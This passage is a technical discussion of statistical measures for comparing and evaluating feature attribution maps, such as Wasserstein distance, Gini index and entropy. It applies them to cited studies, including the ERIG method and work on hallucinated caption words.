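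The KS distance is a poor choice for detecting differences in the tails. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI in physics, notes that it is most sensitive near the centre of the distributions. The two 1,000-pixel maps from the discussion of capping differ only in five pixels, which score 1 in the first map and 100 in the second. The KS distance between them is only 0.005, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.495, more than four times the first map's mean score.

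The Wasserstein distance can also distinguish maps with the same mean and standard deviation. The earlier map with five scores of 0.8 and five of −0.4 has the same mean and standard deviation as Map C, but the distance between them is 0.64. However, a change of baseline can also increase the distance. In Koenen and Wright's example, the scores for X₂ with a zero baseline and with a Shapley-based method have a correlation of 1 and a Wasserstein distance of 2. A researcher who wants to compare only shapes should first subtract each distribution's mean. Scores in different units also need rescaling, and the distance then depends on the rescaling rule.

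The KS distance comes with a significance test. For samples of n and m scores, *Comprehensible Counterfactual Explanation on Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2020) gives the threshold

√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm)),

where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. With α = 5% and ten scores per map, the threshold is 0.61. With 50,176 pixels per map it is 0.009, so the test would call almost any two attribution methods different. It also assumes independent scores. If 196 independent numbers lie behind each map, as in the Grad-CAM example, the threshold rises to 0.14.

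### Distances in practice

Few studies appear to use these distances to compare the score distributions of different attribution methods. Most studies that apply them to score values keep the method fixed and look for changes in the data or the model.

*Explanation Shift* (2023) uses KS tests on SHAP scores to detect changes in incoming data. In one experiment, two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0 in the old data and 0.2 in the new data. Each feature's own distribution is unchanged, so a KS test on either feature finds no change, but the tests on SHAP scores detected one. This can happen, for example, when a model multiplies the two features. With the old data as the baseline, each feature's SHAP score is half the product, so its average rises from 0 to 0.1 when the features become correlated.

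A later work on the same problem, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), includes KS and Wasserstein distances among its baselines. These baselines measure changes in the inputs or the predictions, not in the attribution scores.

*VeriX-Anon* (2026) applies the Wasserstein distance directly to SHAP scores. It compares the scores from before and after a cloud provider anonymises a dataset, to check whether the provider used the agreed algorithm. A large distance suggests that it used a different one. The paper uses Wasserstein because the distance is in the same units as the SHAP scores, which makes a threshold easier to interpret, and because it remains defined when the two distributions don't overlap.

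*Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (2024) comes closest to using a distance between distributions to compare methods. It treats each attribution map as a single point with many coordinates and measures the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of a method's maps over a dataset and a uniform reference distribution. The aim is to choose the least complex of several methods that are about equally faithful to the model. The exact distance is difficult to calculate in so many dimensions, so the paper approximates it.

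Any such distance between two samples is usually above zero, even if both come from the same distribution. *UnpredictaBench* corrects for this by pooling its two samples, splitting the pool at random 999 times and subtracting the average Wasserstein distance between the random halves from the distance between the original samples. The same correction could help when comparing SHAP scores from two sets of independent inputs.

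Papers on heatmaps often use the same names for a different calculation. They divide each score by the map's total and treat the results as a probability distribution over positions. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) does this for words, and finds that a modified LSTM network reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between attention weights and gradients by an average of 17 percent. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) uses the divergence to find images for which two models have very different attribution maps. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) compares attribution maps with correct ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the scores must move across the image for the maps to match.

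The two calculations can give opposite answers. If the score of 2 in Map C moves to another feature, the distribution of score values stays the same, so all three distances between the original and changed maps are zero. But no feature has a nonzero score in both maps, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence over positions is at its maximum of 0.693. A paper that reports a divergence between attribution maps therefore needs to state whether it compared score values or positions.

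## Measures of how concentrated the scores are

Concentration indices measure how unevenly the total score is spread across features. Maps B and C differ in this way, but the mean absolute score and the cancellation ratio don't show it. The indices below all use absolute scores, because positive and negative scores can sum to almost zero, which would make a feature's share of the total meaningless.

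### Gini index, entropy and the 80 percent count

Economists use the Gini index to measure income inequality. With the d absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest and s₍ᵢ₎ as the i-th of them, it is

G = Σ (2i − d − 1) s₍ᵢ₎ / (d × Σ s₍ᵢ₎).

Map A's sorted absolute scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, and the multipliers run from −9 to 9 in steps of 2. The products sum to 62, and dividing by 10 × 16 gives 0.39. A map whose scores are all equal gets 0, and a map with a single nonzero score gets (d − 1)/d, which is 0.9 for Map C and almost 1 for an image with thousands of pixels.

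The normalised entropy of the score shares runs the other way. Each feature's share pᵢ is its absolute score divided by the total, and

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln d.

H is 1 if all features have equal shares and 0 if one feature has the whole total. The exponential of the entropy, before division by ln d, gives an effective number of features, which is 7.3 for Map A, 10 for Map B and 1 for Map C.

Histogram entropy sorts the scores into bins and uses the fraction of features in each bin, qₗ, instead of each feature's share of the total:

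H_hist = −Σ qₗ log₂ qₗ.

The 80 percent count is the smallest number of features that together hold at least 80 percent of the total absolute score.

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.39 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Normalised entropy of shares | 0.86 | 1 | 0 |
| Histogram entropy, one bin per distinct score (bits) | 1.97 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 80 percent count | 5 | 8 | 1 |

For Map B, the entropy of shares is at its maximum because all the shares are equal, but the histogram entropy is zero because all ten scores fall into one bin. Histogram entropy measures how varied the scores are, so a low value can mean that almost all scores are zero or that they are all equally large.

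The 80 percent count is the easiest of these measures to explain to a non-specialist, but the cut-off is arbitrary. At 90 percent, the count for Map A is seven features instead of five.

Multiplying a map by a positive constant changes neither the Gini index nor the entropy of shares, so researchers can use both to compare methods with different units. Adding or subtracting a constant does change them. If nine features score 1 and the tenth scores 1.001, the Gini index is about 0.0001 because the scores are nearly equal. Min-max scaling turns them into nine zeros and a 1, which raises the index to 0.9.

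The Gini index and the entropy of shares can also rank two maps differently. Take two maps of 1,000 pixels. In the first, five pixels share half the total score equally and the other 995 share the rest equally. In the second, 200 pixels share the total equally and 800 score zero. The second map is more concentrated by the Gini index (0.8 against 0.495), but the first is more concentrated by entropy (4.95 nats against 5.30, where lower means more concentrated).

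| | Five large scores, busy background | 200 equal scores, empty background |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Normalised entropy of shares | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 80 percent count | 602 | 160 |

The second map is more concentrated by the Gini index and the 80 percent count, while the first is more concentrated by entropy. For a map with only two score levels, the Gini index equals the top group's share of the total score minus its share of the pixels. Spreading the top half of the first map's total score over 50 pixels instead of five would lower its Gini index only from 0.495 to 0.45. Entropy is much more sensitive to the size of the largest scores and would rise from 0.72 to 0.88.

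### Why researchers prefer concentrated maps

Use of the Gini index for attribution maps goes back to Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They argue that explanations are easier to use if only the truly predictive features have significant scores. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) adopts their index on the similar grounds that sparse maps make the important features easier to see.

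The entropy of shares measures how complex an explanation is, counting it as simpler when fewer features hold most of the total. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, credit the measure to Bhatt, Weller and Moura's 2020 paper, *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*.

Both arguments concern readability, not accuracy. If a model adds up ten equally important features, Map B is the correct explanation and its Gini index should be 0. Map C would be easier to read but incorrect for this model.

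Chalasani and colleagues used the index to compare models rather than attribution methods, testing whether adversarial training makes attributions sparser. Adversarial training shifts every feature of each training example by up to a small amount ε, in whatever direction increases the model's loss most, and trains the model on the altered examples. The researchers proved that, in single-layer networks, this tends to shrink the weights of features that are only weakly related to the label. A feature's integrated gradients score in such a network is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so features with near-zero weights also get near-zero scores.

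They compared this with L1 regularisation, a standard technique that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so also pushes weights towards zero. The table shows the average change in the Gini index of integrated gradients maps relative to ordinary training. The first three datasets contain images and the last two contain tabular data.

| Dataset | Gini change, adversarial training | Accuracy drop | Gini change, L1 | Accuracy drop |
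|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | +0.06 | 0.8% | +0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | +0.06 | 4.7% | +0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | +0.081 | 0.57% | +0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | +0.06 | 2.5% | +0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | +0.17 | 0.9% | +0.15 | 0.1% |

Both techniques worked about equally well on the tabular data, where the models had one layer, but L1 regularisation had little effect in the deep networks used for the images. Sparse weights therefore don't guarantee sparse attributions in a deep network.

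The attribution method affected the Gini index less than adversarial training did. On the two tabular datasets, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP had nearly identical average Gini indices, and on MNIST adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 for both. A high index can therefore come from the model, so comparing attribution methods by concentration makes sense only if they explain the same model.

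Chalasani and colleagues report changes instead of the indices themselves because some inputs are already sparse. Most of a digit image is black, so even an ordinary model can have a high index. The effect follows from a simple formula. If a fraction z of the features score zero and the rest have a Gini index of G′, the whole map has an index of

G = z + (1 − z) G′.

For the earlier digit maps, z is nearly 0.8, so the index can't fall much below that for any model. An increase of 0.06 is therefore about 30% of the available range of roughly 0.2.

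### Concentration in random maps

Maps of random numbers show how high these measures can be when a map contains no information about the model. The table gives theoretical values for maps of 224 × 224 pixels with independent scores.

| Random map | Gini index | Normalised entropy of shares | Share of pixels that hold 80% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores | 0.41 | 0.97 | 50% |
| Laplace scores | 0.50 | 0.96 | 44% |
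| Squares of normal scores | 0.64 | 0.93 | 32% |
| Normal scores, with 80% of pixels set to zero | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10% |
| One random pixel, the rest zero | 1.00 | 0 | 0.002% |

A random map can reach any level of concentration. Squaring alone raises the Gini index of noise from 0.41 to 0.64, and setting most pixels to zero raises it to 0.88, although neither step adds information.

Random maps are useful as a reference point. A Gini index of 0.45 on a photograph is close to what pure noise would give, even though it may sound like moderate concentration. A fair reference map should have the same number of pixels and the same share of zeros as the real one, because both affect the measures.

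The entropy column also shows that values for images occupy only a small part of the scale. Normal noise has an entropy of 0.97, although half of its pixels hold 80 percent of the total. Converting entropy to an effective share of the pixels makes small differences easier to judge. At this resolution, a normalised entropy of 0.99 corresponds to 90 percent of the pixels and 0.91 to 38 percent.

### Five measures on six methods

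Myana and colleagues compared several of these measures on real networks. Their paper introduces an attribution method, entropy-regularised integrated gradients (ERIG), and a measure of noise, so they were testing their own method partly with their own metric.

ERIG follows a path from a baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does. At each step, it divides the change in the output among the pixels with the weights

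wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. A high temperature τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the pixels with the largest gradients. The weights sum to 1 at every step, so ERIG satisfies completeness.

The other five methods were integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three variants of integrated gradients. IDGI divides the change in the model's output at each step among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. Blur integrated gradients removes blur from the image step by step, and guided integrated gradients chooses a path that avoids large gradients.

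The researchers computed five measures of concentration and compressibility for six image networks. Besides the Gini index and the two entropies, they used JPEG compression, on the assumption that a simple picture compresses well. One JPEG measure divides the compressed file size by the uncompressed size, and the other is the error that compression introduces. For ResNet101, a convolutional network, the results were as follows:

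| Method | Gini index | Normalised entropy of shares | Histogram entropy | JPEG size ratio | JPEG error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.699 | 0.9976 | 5.94 | 0.396 | 3.35 |
| IDGI | 0.835 | 0.8910 | 4.53 | 0.279 | 2.67 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.730 | 0.9978 | 5.67 | 0.387 | 3.33 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.9980 | 4.60 | 0.327 | 3.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.600 | 0.9968 | 6.68 | 0.493 | 3.71 |
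| ERIG | 0.747 | 0.8748 | 4.23 | 0.267 | 2.57 |

ERIG is the most concentrated method by every measure except the Gini index, where it ranks third. ERIG had the lowest value of both entropies on all six networks, while IDGI had the highest Gini index on five. The rankings differ most for guided integrated gradients, which on ResNet101 is the second most concentrated method by the Gini index and the least concentrated by the entropy of shares.

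Myana and colleagues attribute the conflicting results for IDGI and ERIG to differences between the two methods' maps. IDGI puts much of its total on a few isolated, extremely large scores, which improves its Gini index, but the scores around them still fluctuate. ERIG's maps have no such spikes and little background noise, which improves their results on the entropy and compression measures.

This explanation fits histogram entropy and compression, which depend on how varied the background is, but it is less convincing for the entropy of shares. In the earlier example with 1,000 pixels, the map with the empty background was more concentrated by the Gini index, and the map with a few huge scores was more concentrated by the entropy of shares, the reverse of what Myana and colleagues describe. A difference in preprocessing may matter more. They computed the Gini index on a display version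 of each map, with scores from 0 to 1, and the other four measures on an 8-bit greyscale picture, with whole numbers from 0 to 255.

### Where the greyscale picture puts zero

An 8-bit image can't store negative numbers, so a signed map has to be shifted before conversion. Min-max scaling turns a score of zero into mid-grey if the lowest and highest scores are about equally far from zero. Every irrelevant pixel then has a sizeable share of the total in the entropy formula. For example, if two pixels in a 224 × 224 map score 1 and −1 and the rest score zero, the normalised entropy of the absolute scores is 0.06, but after the shift it is almost exactly 1.

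Myana and colleagues' definition of the greyscale picture gives its range but not the position of zero. Their results suggest that zero did move for the methods with signed gradients:

- **The entropies are too high.** Integrated gradients, its blur and guided variants and SmoothGrad have entropies above 0.996 on all six networks. Unsigned normal noise would have about 0.97.
- **They don't fit the Gini indices.** In a 224 × 224 map, a Gini index of 0.70 is only possible if the normalised entropy is below 0.98. Integrated gradients has 0.70 and 0.9976 on ResNet101, so the two numbers can't describe the same scores.
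- **The order is backwards.** Among these four methods, a higher Gini index should usually go with a lower entropy. On ResNet101 it goes with a higher one in every case. The other networks show the same pattern, apart from two ties in entropy and one reversed pair of methods. A mid-grey zero would produce exactly this, since the more pixels score near zero, the more uniform the grey.

The entropies of IDGI and ERIG are between 0.82 and 0.94, much lower than those of the other four methods. Both use squared gradients, so a pixel's score can only be negative if the output falls along part of the path. If their scores are mostly positive, a score of zero is still drawn as nearly black, and the shift hardly affects them. This gap may therefore be mainly due to how negative scores are drawn in the picture.

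The shift creates a different problem for ERIG. Even a pixel with a gradient of zero gets exp(0) = 1 in the numerator, so every pixel receives the same minimum weight plus whatever its gradient adds. Stretching the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 255 removes most of this minimum weight, as in the earlier example with scores of 1 and 1.001, so the picture can look concentrated even if the scores are nearly equal. Computing both measures on the absolute values of the original scores would avoid these problems.

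### The noise metric

Myana and colleagues also argue that concentration doesn't measure noise. Their metric estimates the variance σ² of the fine-grained, unstructured variation in a map and reports −log₁₀ σ², so higher values mean less noise. On ResNet101, ERIG scored 16.8, SmoothGrad 10.1, IDGI 9.4 and integrated gradients 6.6. SmoothGrad had the lowest Gini index of the six methods, but its maps were the second least noisy by this metric.

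Across the 36 combinations of method and network, the noise metric's rank correlation with the concentration and compression measures was at most 0.66, and at most 0.43 without ERIG. Its correlation was between 0.91 and 0.93 with two measures of stability, meaning how much a map changes when the input changes slightly.

The strong correlation may partly come from the scale of the scores. Dividing every score in a map by ten raises the noise metric by 2 and makes the map seem ten times more stable by those two measures, although the heatmap looks the same. The noise metric's correlation with a third stability measure, which corrects for the size of the scores, was only about 0.5, or about 0.2 without ERIG. Myana and colleagues acknowledge the difference in scaling. ERIG's high values on the noise metric could therefore partly reflect how little its attribution scores vary in absolute terms.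 Applying second-moment normalisation to each map first would put the noise estimates on a common scale.

A concentration index can increase because a method has removed noise from the background or because it has concentrated the total attribution on a few noisy pixels. The index doesn't depend on where those pixels are in the image.

### How resolution changes the result

An explanation's concentration index can change with its resolution. The table shows two changes to Maps A and C. The first splits each feature into 100 equal parts, as software does when it enlarges a coarse heatmap. The second adds 90 irrelevant features to the original ten.

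| Map | Gini index | Normalised entropy of shares | 80 percent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.39 | 0.86 | 5 of 10 |
| A, each feature split into 100 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 490 of 1,000 |
| A, 90 zeros added | 0.94 | 0.43 | 5 of 100 |
| C, original | 0.9 | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| C, each feature split into 100 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 80 of 1,000 |
| C, 90 zeros added | 0.99 | 0 | 1 of 100 |

Splitting each cell of a map into pixels with equal scores leaves the Gini index unchanged but moves the normalised entropy towards 1, which puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage in comparisons by entropy. If one cell of a 14 × 14 map has all the relevance and software copies it to a block of 256 pixels, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.51. Adding zeros doesn't change the 80 percent count but moves the Gini index towards 1, so a wide black border could make any method look concentrated by the Gini index.

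*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* found that a difference between models appeared only at coarse resolutions. CLIP is a network that represents images and text in a common space. The researchers trained a linear model to predict CLIP's representation of a photograph from a brain scan of someone looking at it. They then masked patches of the photograph, from 3 to 65 pixels wide, and measured how much this reduced the match between the predicted and actual representations. They repeated this for four versions of CLIP with adversarial training.

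At full resolution, the models looked almost the same. The average normalised entropy was 0.991 for standard CLIP and between 0.986 and 0.990 for the other versions. The average Gini index was about 0.23 for standard CLIP and between 0.23 and 0.28 for the others, a smaller difference than Chalasani and colleagues found on images. The Gini index varied widely between photographs, though. For one participant, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.46 with standard CLIP and from 0.05 to 0.69 with one of the adversarially trained versions.

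The researchers then made the maps coarser by keeping only the highest score in each block of pixels. As the blocks grew, the entropy stayed about the same for standard CLIP and fell steadily for the adversarially trained versions. Averaging the scores in each block instead showed a similar difference between the models.

For example, if four pixels in a row of 16 score 1 and the rest score 0, the normalised entropy is 0.5 wherever the four are. Dividing the row into four blocks of four and keeping only the highest score in each block changes the entropy. It falls to 0 if the four pixels are all in one block, because only that block scores 1, and rises to 1 if there is one in each block, because every block then scores 1. The decline for the adversarially trained versions therefore suggests that their high scores form larger clusters.

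The formula could also explain part of the decline. Coarsening a smooth map hardly changes how uneven it is, but it reduces ln d, which widens the gap between the entropy and 1. For a smooth map, an entropy of 0.987 at 224 × 224 pixels would fall to about 0.973 at 14 × 14. The Gini index doesn't have this problem, and it also changed more for the adversarially trained versions, so the formula probably isn't the whole explanation.

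The position of zero may also matter. Masking a patch can improve the match, which gives a negative score, but the paper's entropy formula requires non-negative scores. The researchers normalised the maps beforehand. If they used min-max scaling, irrelevant pixels may have received positive shares. That would help explain why the average Gini index was well below the 0.41 of normal noise, although large masks also produce smooth, evenly spread maps.

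## What the tails show about sign and magnitude

Concentration indices ignore whether a large score supports or opposes the prediction. In a signed map, strong support lies in the upper tail and strong opposition in the lower one. Researchers can therefore use the tails to examine what kind of evidence a model relied on, if the method can return negative scores and a score of zero means no contribution.

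### Reading the 5% and 95% quantiles together

A change in a single quantile can have several causes. The 5% quantile can fall because every score dropped, because some features oppose the prediction more strongly, or because every score grew in magnitude. The table shows Map A after each of these changes.

| Change to Map A | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.55 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
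| Shift: subtract 1 from every score | −3.55 | −1 | 2 | −8 |
| Longer lower tail: double the negative scores | −5.1 | 0 | 3 | −5 |
| Widening: double every score | −5.1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The last two rows have the same 5% quantile, and only the 95% quantile separates them. To compare two groups of maps, such as those for correct and incorrect predictions, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Check that the method can return negative scores. If it can't, the 5% quantile measures the weakest support instead of the strongest opposition.
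2. Compute the 5% quantile, the median and the 95% quantile of each map before any capping or min-max scaling.
3. Compare the groups. If all three values move in the same direction, the scores have shifted. If only the 5% quantile falls, the lower tail is longer. If the 5% quantile falls and the 95% quantile rises, the distribution has widened.
4. If it has widened, apply second-moment normalisation and compare again. A difference that disappears was only a difference in overall scale.

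A shift changes the mean, so for a complete method it requires a change in the model's output or the baseline. Widening is harder to interpret because it can come from stronger evidence on both sides, from noise or from a change of units.

The 5% quantile also misses negative scores that occur in fewer than 5% of pixels. In a 224 × 224 map, 2,500 pixels are slightly less than 5% of the total, so they could all strongly oppose the prediction without making the quantile negative. A 1% quantile would detect them but has a larger sampling error.

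### Skewness and kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how far its extreme scores stand out from the rest. With μ for the mean and s for the standard deviation of the d scores, they are

skewness = [(a₁ − μ)³ + … + (a_d − μ)³] / (d s³),

kurtosis = [(a₁ − μ)⁴ + … + (a_d − μ)⁴] / (d s⁴).

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation, so a symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for a Laplace distribution. Some software subtracts 3 and reports the "excess" kurtosis. The last two maps in the table are new and, like the others, sum to 2.

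| Map | Skewness | Kurtosis | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.88 | −2.55 | 3 |
| B | Undefined | Undefined | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.67 | 8.11 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nine scores of −1, one of 11 | 2.67 | 8.11 | −1 | 5.6 |
| Nine scores of 1, one of −7 | −2.67 | 8.11 | −3.4 | 1 |

Map A has long tails on both sides of zero, but they nearly balance, so its skewness is close to 0. Its kurtosis is also low, because no score lies more than 1.65 standard deviations from the mean. Neither number shows that Map A contains far more opposing evidence than Map C.

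Skewness doesn't show the sign of the evidence either, since it measures deviations from the mean instead of from zero. Map C and the map below it both have a skewness of 2.67, even though Map C has no opposing features and nine of the ten features in the other map oppose the prediction.

Both statistics depend on the number of features. The largest possible skewness for d scores is (d − 2)/√(d − 1), which Map C reaches. Adding 90 irrelevant features to it raises the skewness from 2.67 to 9.85. Cubes and fourth powers also give a few extreme pixels great influence. A more robust measure of asymmetry uses only quantiles:

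[Q(0.95) + Q(0.05) − 2 Q(0.5)] / [Q(0.95) − Q(0.05)].

It ranges from −1 to 1 and gives 0.08 for Map A and 1 for Map C.

### How methods shape their own tails

Two methods can produce different tails for the same model and input. The simplest cause is clipping negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does. Clipping Map A this way removes its lower tail and raises its skewness from 0.05 to 0.85.

LRP rules control the tails more gradually, which is why the violin plots of different rules had different shapes. Binder and colleagues use a rule with a parameter β. When a neuron has relevance R, the inputs that raised its value receive (1 + β)R in total and the inputs that lowered it receive −βR. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contributed 3 and −1:

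| β | Score of the positive input | Score of the negative input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | −6 |

Every row sums to 2, so the sum can't be used to tell which value a researcher chose. The effect can also build up over layers, since with β = 1 the total absolute relevance can triple at each layer if none of it cancels.

In some experiments, Binder and colleagues instead set β separately for each neuron, so that the ratio of negative to positive relevance matches the ratio in the neuron's inputs. In the example the ratio is 1 to 3, which gives β = 0.5 and returns the original contributions, 3 and −1. The formula in their supplement has a sign error and would give β = 0.25. It could never give a β above 0.5, so their cap of 3 on β would have no effect. The correct β grows without limit as a neuron's positive and negative inputs become closer to equal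 in size, which explains why they needed a cap.

### Why a positive sum doesn't fix the tails

Binder and colleagues also argue that positive scores should dominate when a ReLU network produces a positive logit. If the output layer's bias is zero or negative, the weighted inputs to that logit must sum to more than zero, and so must their scores. Neurons that output zero receive no relevance. If every other neuron passes all its relevance to its inputs and none is assigned to biases, the total remains positive at every layer down to the pixels.

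The condition that neurons pass on exactly the relevance they receive is essential. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − 10) has no positive bias. With inputs 1 and 10.5, its output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A rule that passes on all relevance gives scores of 1 and −0.5, which sum to 0.5. Gradient times input gives 1 and −10.5, which sum to −9.5. Integrated gradients can also sum to a negative number when the logit is positive, if the logit is higher at the baseline than at the input.

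Even when the argument holds, it shows only that total support exceeds total opposition. It doesn't establish how many features support the prediction or how long each tail is. In both maps added above, support exceeds opposition by 2, but in one of them nine of the ten features oppose the prediction, and in the other the score with the largest magnitude is negative. In Map A, support outweighs opposition by only 9 to 7. "Dominantly positive" therefore overstates what the argument proves.

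### Heavy tails in random networks

Some theory predicts heavy-tailed gradients in deep networks even before training. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with random weights. They measured the size of the change in the whole output vector when the input moves slightly in a fixed direction. The logarithm of the squared size is approximately normal, so the size itself has a long upper tail. For normally distributed weights, the variance of this logarithm is about

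5 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_L),

where n₁ to n_L are the widths of the L layers. It equals 1 for 20 layers of 100 neurons. In that case, the middle 95 percent of random networks differ in sensitivity by a factor of up to about 7. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the factor falls to about 1.9.

*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) gives an exact kurtosis for the output of a linear network, one without ReLUs or other nonlinear units. With L layers of width m, it is

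3 × ((m + 2)/m)^(L−1).

For ten layers, the formula gives 15.5 at a width of 10 and 3.6 at a width of 100. It also applies to a single gradient score, because in a linear network without biases, a feature's gradient equals the output when that feature is set to 1 and the rest to 0.

However, both results describe how scores vary across random networks, whereas an attribution map comes from a single network. In the linear case, a pixel's gradient is a weighted sum over the neurons of the first layer. The pixel's weights to these neurons are random, but each neuron's effect on the output is the same for every pixel. Within one map, the gradients are therefore independent draws from a single normal distribution, with a kurtosis near 3. The tail across networks is heavy because all the pixels in a map share a scale that varies from network to network.

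This theory therefore can't explain heavy tails within the map of a trained network, but multiplying by the input can contribute to them. If gradients and pixel values were independent and normal with means of zero, their products would have a kurtosis of 9. Gradient times input can thus have heavier tails than the plain gradient without any difference in what the model learned.

### Grounded and hallucinated words in image captions

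Captioning models describe an image word by word and sometimes hallucinate, naming objects that aren't there. *Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the tails reveal what a model relied on, by checking whether a word's attribution map differs when the word is hallucinated. If a model guesses "man" from the preceding words without seeing a man, the word might have little support in the image and some opposition.

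They used an LSTM captioning model with attention, trained on the Flickr30K photo dataset. They took the 20 object words, including "dog", "water" and "man", that appeared most often in its captions for the test images. The model had used these words correctly in 1,027 cases, which they call grounded, and hallucinated them in 715.

Five methods each produced an attribution map over the image for every word, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation scores by the Grad-CAM map. Each map was then reduced to its 5% quantile, median, maximum and mean.

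They then measured how well each statistic separated the two groups by its AUC, the probability that a random grounded word has a higher value than a random hallucinated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC below 0.5 means hallucinated words tend to have higher values, so 0.4 separates the groups as well as 0.6.

| Statistic | LRP | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Attention | Guided backpropagation |
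|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 0.602 | 0.439 | 0.594 | 0.560 | 0.462 |
| Median | 0.582 | 0.536 | 0.573 | 0.514 | 0.517 |
| Maximum | 0.517 | 0.574 | 0.558 | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| Mean | 0.580 | 0.432 | 0.586 | 0.531 | 0.465 |

For LRP, the 5% quantile separates the groups best, and the maximum barely separates them. Hallucinated words tend to have lower scores at the bottom of the map, while the strongest support is about the same across groups. This is consistent with a longer lower tail. But the median also separates the groups, so part of the difference may be a downward shift of the whole map.

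The LRP mean is informative here because the image isn't the only input. LRP divides a word's relevance between the pixels and the preceding words, so completeness fixes only their combined total. If a word has a logit of 5 and the preceding words receive a total relevance of 6, the pixel scores must sum to −1. A model that relies on language alone could produce this pattern.

Guided Grad-CAM shows a different pattern. Grounded words tend to have a lower 5% quantile but a higher maximum, which suggests that both tails widen when the object is present. The mean is lower for grounded words, so the negative scores appear to grow more in total than the positive ones. Guided backpropagation shows the same pattern more weakly.

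### Where the negative scores fall

Another test by Sun and colleagues supports this reading. They took correctly predicted object words from a second dataset, MSCOCO2017, and measured what share of a map's total positive score fell inside a box around the object. They then repeated the calculation with the absolute values of the negative scores.

The share of the negative total that fell inside the box was low for LRP and high for Guided Grad-CAM. Sun and colleagues conclude that the sign of an LRP score distinguishes support from opposition, while large Guided Grad-CAM scores of either sign mark relevant pixels.

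A possible explanation is that guided backpropagation can still give pixels scores of either sign. It discards negative gradients at the ReLUs, but the first layer's filters have both positive and negative weights. At the edge of a dog, for example, brightening one side and darkening the other might both strengthen the response. A grounded word would then produce large scores of both signs on the object, and a lower 5% quantile would indicate more visual evidence instead of more opposition.

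LRP's negative scores have a different origin. For the convolutional layers, Sun and colleagues used the β = 0 rule above, which passes relevance only to inputs that raised a neuron's value and never reverses the sign of that relevance. The negative scores must therefore originate in the language part of the model, which assigns negative relevance to some image features. The map has fine detail, but its signs, which indicate support or opposition, come from the much coarser grid of image features.

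The localisation test doesn't confirm the full interpretation, because it includes only correct words. A hallucinated object has no box, so the test can't show where the negative scores of hallucinated words fall.

### How strong the captioning evidence is

With 1,027 and 715 words, the standard error of an AUC near 0.6 is roughly 0.014. LRP's 5% quantile is about seven standard errors above chance, so the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error. But the standard error assumes that the words are independent, and several can come from the same caption.

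The effect is still weak. If the values in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.602 would correspond to a gap of 0.37 standard deviations between the averages. A cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 57 percent of the words correctly, less than the 59 percent achieved by calling every word grounded.

LRP also has no clear advantage over a weight that the model already computes. The model's attention mechanism includes a gate that weights the image relative to the text so far. The image's share of the total weight has an AUC of 0.6005, only 0.002 below LRP's best result.

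Grad-CAM makes the interpretation of the 5% quantile less certain. Sun and colleagues use the usual version, which clips negative values, so its maps can't contain opposing evidence. Yet its AUC of 0.594 is less than one standard error below LRP's. The 5% quantile is zero if at least 5 percent of a map is zero, so Grad-CAM's result depends on maps in which almost every location has some support. The result suggests that these maps are more common or stronger for grounded words.

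Attention weights can't be negative either. They sum to 1 over the image, so a higher 5% quantile means the attention is more evenly spread. Their mean should be the same for every word, so the mean's AUC of 0.531 probably reflects chance or processing of the map, such as enlarging it to the size of the image.

The AUC table also omits the quantile values, so it shows that LRP's 5% quantile is usually lower for hallucinated words but not how far below zero it lies. The table doesn't include the 95% quantile either. Sun and colleagues used the maximum instead, which depends on a single pixel and is noisier, so LRP's upper tail could differ between the groups without the maximum showing it. For Guided Grad-CAM, the two AUCs don't prove that the same words have wider tails on both sides. Calculating the AUC of Q(0.95) − Q(0.05) would test this directly.

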